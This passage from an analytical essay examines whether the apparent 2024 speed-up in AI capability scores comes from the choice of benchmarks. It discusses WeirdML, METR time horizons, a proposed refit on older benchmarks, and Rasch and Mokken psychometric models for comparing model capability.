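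To remove the acceleration completely, an analyst would have to compress the scale by a factor of 1.85 above the level of the best models of April 2024, which scored about 127 points. Curves for benchmarks that measure only capabilities above 127 would stay logistic and become 1.85 times as steep. Curves for benchmarks that cover both sides of 127 would need a kink there, so only these benchmarks can show whether the compressed scale is wrong.

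WeirdML is in that group. With its slope and difficulty in the current index, a model at 127 points has an expected score of 19%, and one at 162 points, 79%. WeirdML therefore covers the whole period on its own, and progress on it looks steady, which favors the explanation based on newer benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that progress may look steady for a different reason, which is that WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect.

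METR's time horizons show an acceleration too, but Lewis doubts that this is independent support. METR's suite also combines different sets of tasks, and the share that the best models complete starts rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the very short tasks end and the longer ones begin. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up at that point. Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data is evidence against this explanation, because correcting for the uneven difficulty they found would make the recent acceleration larger.

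The most informative refit would use the same benchmarks before and after spring 2024. It would drop every benchmark released after 2023, remove the penalty on slopes and keep the models from both periods. If the ratio stayed near 1.9, newer benchmarks could not have caused the bend, but if it fell toward 1, they probably caused it. The result would be imprecise, because only a few older benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond, were hard enough to separate the best models of 2025.

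The commenter proposed similar tests, including scoring each model only on benchmarks older than itself and letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it. Lewis expected the acceleration to survive a change of curve and to weaken only mildly on older benchmarks. Lewis would not count survival as confirmation, but would treat failure as strong evidence against the acceleration. This is too one-sided, because if failing the test counts strongly against the acceleration, passing it has to count somewhat in its favor.

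Lewis also suggested simulating how far the curves would have to depart from a shared shape to produce a false acceleration. The compressed scale gives one answer, which is that every benchmark that covers both sides of 127 would have to become 1.85 times as steep at that point. A kink that large should be visible on benchmarks with many scores on both sides, so this is a fairly demanding alternative explanation to faster progress.

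### Equal slopes or order alone

Psychometrics offers two stricter ways to handle the problem. The Rasch model gives every question the same slope:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = C − D

Here s is the chance of a correct answer. If one model is 1 unit more capable than another, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every question, easy or hard. A unit therefore means the same thing whichever questions the models answer. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since gaining 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor against any opponent.

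A Rasch index would need benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, and existing benchmarks are far from that. By the index's slopes, a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML. Even if the slopes were nearly equal, equal steps on a Rasch index would be equal steps in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis points out that these need not be equal steps in, say, mathematical ability.

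The Mokken model assumes much less about each question's curve, which can have any shape as long as more capable models do at least as well on the question as less capable ones. A stricter version also doesn't allow the curves to cross, so the questions have the same order of difficulty for all models. Either version supports ranking models by their total scores on the same questions, but doesn't measure how far apart they are in capability, so it can't show whether progress sped up in 2024.

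Ranking models doesn't measure how far apart they are in capability. Lewis gives the example of a developer holding back a far stronger model. Releasing it in one step raises the top rank by one, while releasing a hundred intermediate versions first raises it by a hundred, even though the final model is the same. Trends fitted to record-setting models can have a milder form of this problem, because frequent releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI checked for this by interpolating between releases day by day, and its main conclusions held.

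With order alone, an analyst can still compare developers' speed over the same range of capability. If one developer takes 12 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's and another takes 18, the first is faster, however far apart the levels are. The analyst can also say that one developer reached a given level nine months after another, because that gap is measured in months.
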